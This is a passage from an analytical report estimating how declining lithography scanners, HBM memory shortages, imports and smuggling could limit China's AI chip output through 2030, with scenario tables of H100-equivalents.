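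### What could spoil the reallocation

The scanners still working in 2030 would also have to be accurate enough to make AI chips. Most of China's scanners belong to ASML's NXT:1980 family, which Patel and colleagues consider perfectly capable of making 7 nm chips, so the model shouldn't be a problem. But a fab needs scanners that are in good condition and closely matched to one another. If only one in five of the 30 surviving scanners met that standard, six would be usable, about the most that making today's AI chips could require.

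The scanners would also have to be in the right fabs. Moving one means dismantling it and setting it up again, which the toolmaker normally does. It would be easier to leave the machines where they are and change what they print. TrendForce reports that SMIC plans to keep utilization around 95% and reserve the rest for research, so making more wafers for AI would mean making fewer for other customers.

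Phone chips are the obvious candidates to cut. Patel and colleagues argue that China has no strategic reason to make them at SMIC, since TSMC can make them for Oppo and Xiaomi. But Huawei can't use TSMC, so it would lose much of its phone business if SMIC stopped making phone chips. It would also lose the chips it is using to develop a method of stacking one layer of logic on another, which it plans to use in an Ascend chip in 2030. Starting with large AI dies would be much harder, because each stack needs two good dies.

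Other AI companies want the same wafers. Cambricon, a Chinese rival of Huawei, plans to more than triple its chip output in 2026, from an expected 142,000 in 2025, using SMIC's 7 nm process, according to 3DTested's *Chinese tech firm Cambricon looks to step into Nvidia void*. The same article gives a reported yield of only 20% for two of Cambricon's chips. If Huawei's Ascend 950 dies had the same yield, its 2026 output would need about 96,000 wafers, which would be expensive, but still only four to eight scanners.

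Etching, deposition or inspection tools may run short before scanners do. Multi-patterning depends on all three, so a shortage could leave working scanners idle. Chinese companies already sell etching tools to advanced fabs, so McGuire overstated foreign control when he told Congress that five American, Dutch and Japanese companies make all advanced etching and deposition tools and all inspection tools. His claim is closer to the truth for inspection. SMIC could reserve these tools for AI chips too, though nobody has published figures on how many it would need.

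### Memory may run short first

HBM consists of stacked DRAM dies, and AI chips need it to supply data quickly enough. Samsung and others sold China about 13 million stacks before US controls took full effect at the end of 2024. Samsung shipped 7 million of those in the month between the announcement and the deadline, according to Patel and colleagues. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026.

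The Chinese memory maker CXMT can't yet make enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to replace foreign supply. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that CXMT would make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of the 910C chips. They thought China's fabs could make logic dies for more than 5 million of these chips. On those figures, China could lose about 94% of its capacity for AI logic before logic dies limited chip output more than HBM did. Even in the fast decline, losing that much would take about four years. If HBM production grew, logic dies would become the tighter limit sooner.

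Two pieces of evidence support their view that HBM is the main bottleneck. In trade talks, Beijing asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM, but not those on lithography tools. Huawei also designed the 950PR, which makes up half its 2026 output, to use other memory. The 950PR can move 1.6 terabytes a second to and from memory, compared with 4 for the 950DT. It is therefore better at processing a user's prompt than at generating the answer, which requires more reading from memory.

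That workaround also shows how forecasts based on HBM can be wrong. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to make fewer than a million chips in 2026 unless it got more foreign HBM. Epoch AI now expects 1.5 million, although the extra chips are less useful for some work. MERICS, a German research institute, reports that Chinese memory makers are also considering DDR5, another type of memory that is cheaper and slower than HBM. An HBM shortage might therefore make Huawei's chips worse before it reduces their number.

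A cut-off would come in the middle of CXMT's expansion. SemiAnalysis estimates, which Epoch AI uses, have CXMT's HBM capacity growing from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 55,000 a year later and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Besides scanners, CXMT needs tools that etch vertical holes through each die and fill them with metal. Patel and colleagues report that it can still buy leading versions of these tools from Japan. If Japan joined the cut-off, CXMT would lose that source, though it has stockpiled years' worth of equipment.

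CXMT may also have more American help left to lose than SMIC. McGuire says that the ban on work by Americans at advanced fabs covers CXMT but is harder to enforce there because the company is not on the Entity List. In 2024, Patel and colleagues reported that a change in how the rules measure DRAM had taken CXMT's process out of the restricted category. It is unclear from the sources how much servicing CXMT still gets from American toolmakers.

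Small faults do more damage in a stack than in a single die. If each layer has a probability y of surviving the stacking process, the probability that a stack of n layers survives is yⁿ. When y falls from 97% to 95%, the yield of an 8-layer stack drops from 78% to 66%, and that of a 12-layer stack from 69% to 54%. These values of y are hypothetical, but they illustrate why memory makers would find it hard to move to taller stacks with badly maintained tools.

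CXMT could put AI first too, by making HBM instead of ordinary memory. Epoch AI's figures imply that CXMT will be able to process about 380,000 DRAM wafers a month in mid-2027, with only a little over a tenth of that capacity used for HBM. Converting more capacity to HBM would require extra etching and stacking equipment and leave less memory for Chinese phones and computers.

### A rough limit for 2030

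Logic and memory would compete for the same scanners. Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, with Huawei at 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, assumes that China makes 600,000 HBM wafers a month. If each wafer takes 20 immersion exposures, which is a guess, HBM production would occupy about 120 scanners. The logic dies would need another 31 to 92, for a total of 151 to 212.

After a fast decline, 30 scanners would be left, or 14–20% of that number. If they printed only AI chips and HBM, Huawei could make about 2.5 million H100-equivalents a year. After a slow decline, there would be enough scanners, but CXMT's frozen capacity would limit output. If CXMT used half of its DRAM capacity for HBM, it could make 190,000 HBM wafers a month, enough for about 4 to 6 million H100-equivalents.

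The next table compares these limits with what would happen if AI chip output fell along with the rest of chip output. Its first column applies the percentages for working 950 dies to Huawei's 2026 output.

| Annual output at the end of 2030, in millions of H100-equivalents | Every product shrinks equally | AI chips come first |
|---|---|---|
| Fast decline | 0.06 | 2.5 |
| Slow decline | 0.5 | 4–6 |

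The figures in the last column are upper limits. To reach 2.5 million, every immersion scanner left in China would have to work on AI chips, whoever owned it, and Huawei would still have to improve its designs as planned. The real figure would probably be well below that. Even so, which chips Beijing chose to protect could matter more than how fast the scanners declined. If it were willing to give up phone chips and ordinary memory, it could keep AI chip production above its 2026 level for years, even if the scanners were failing rapidly.

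Packaging is less likely to limit China's AI chip supply. China has large and experienced packaging companies, and Epoch AI finds that US controls don't cover most of the tools for bonding dies together.

### Imported and smuggled chips

Imports could replace much or all of what China lost. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip in China. An H200 has faster memory than an H100 but about the same computing power, so 880,000 of them would match Huawei's 2026 output. McGuire calculated that if Nvidia sold China 3 million H200s in 2026, China could not make as much computing power itself in a year until 2028 or 2029. Three million H200s a year would also exceed the 2.5 million H100-equivalents that Huawei could make after a fast decline.

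Sales on that scale did not follow. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* reports that regulators have stalled H200 shipments, and in May Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had "largely conceded" the Chinese market to Huawei, according to Forkast. Either government could still change this. Beijing has discouraged companies from buying Nvidia chips while domestic ones improve, but it would have less reason to if Chinese fabs were failing. Congress, however, is considering, alongside the MATCH Act, a ban on sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China.

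Smuggled HBM would be especially valuable after a cut-off, because China would probably have more logic dies than HBM to go with them. Epoch AI considers an extreme case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese suppliers. That would raise Huawei's output from just under 1 million H100-equivalents to about 11 million, but it would cost more than $40 billion, and Epoch AI calls smuggling on that scale implausible. Huawei would also need about ten times as many logic dies, which would take roughly 30 to 70 scanners to make. In the fast decline, China would have about 120 scanners left at the end of 2028.

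Chinese companies can also use chips that never enter China. Patel and colleagues report that ByteDance rents Nvidia's Blackwell chips abroad from providers such as Oracle and Google, and has trained models in the United States. Scanner wear in China doesn't affect that supply, but the US government could cut it off much faster than any scanner would wear out.
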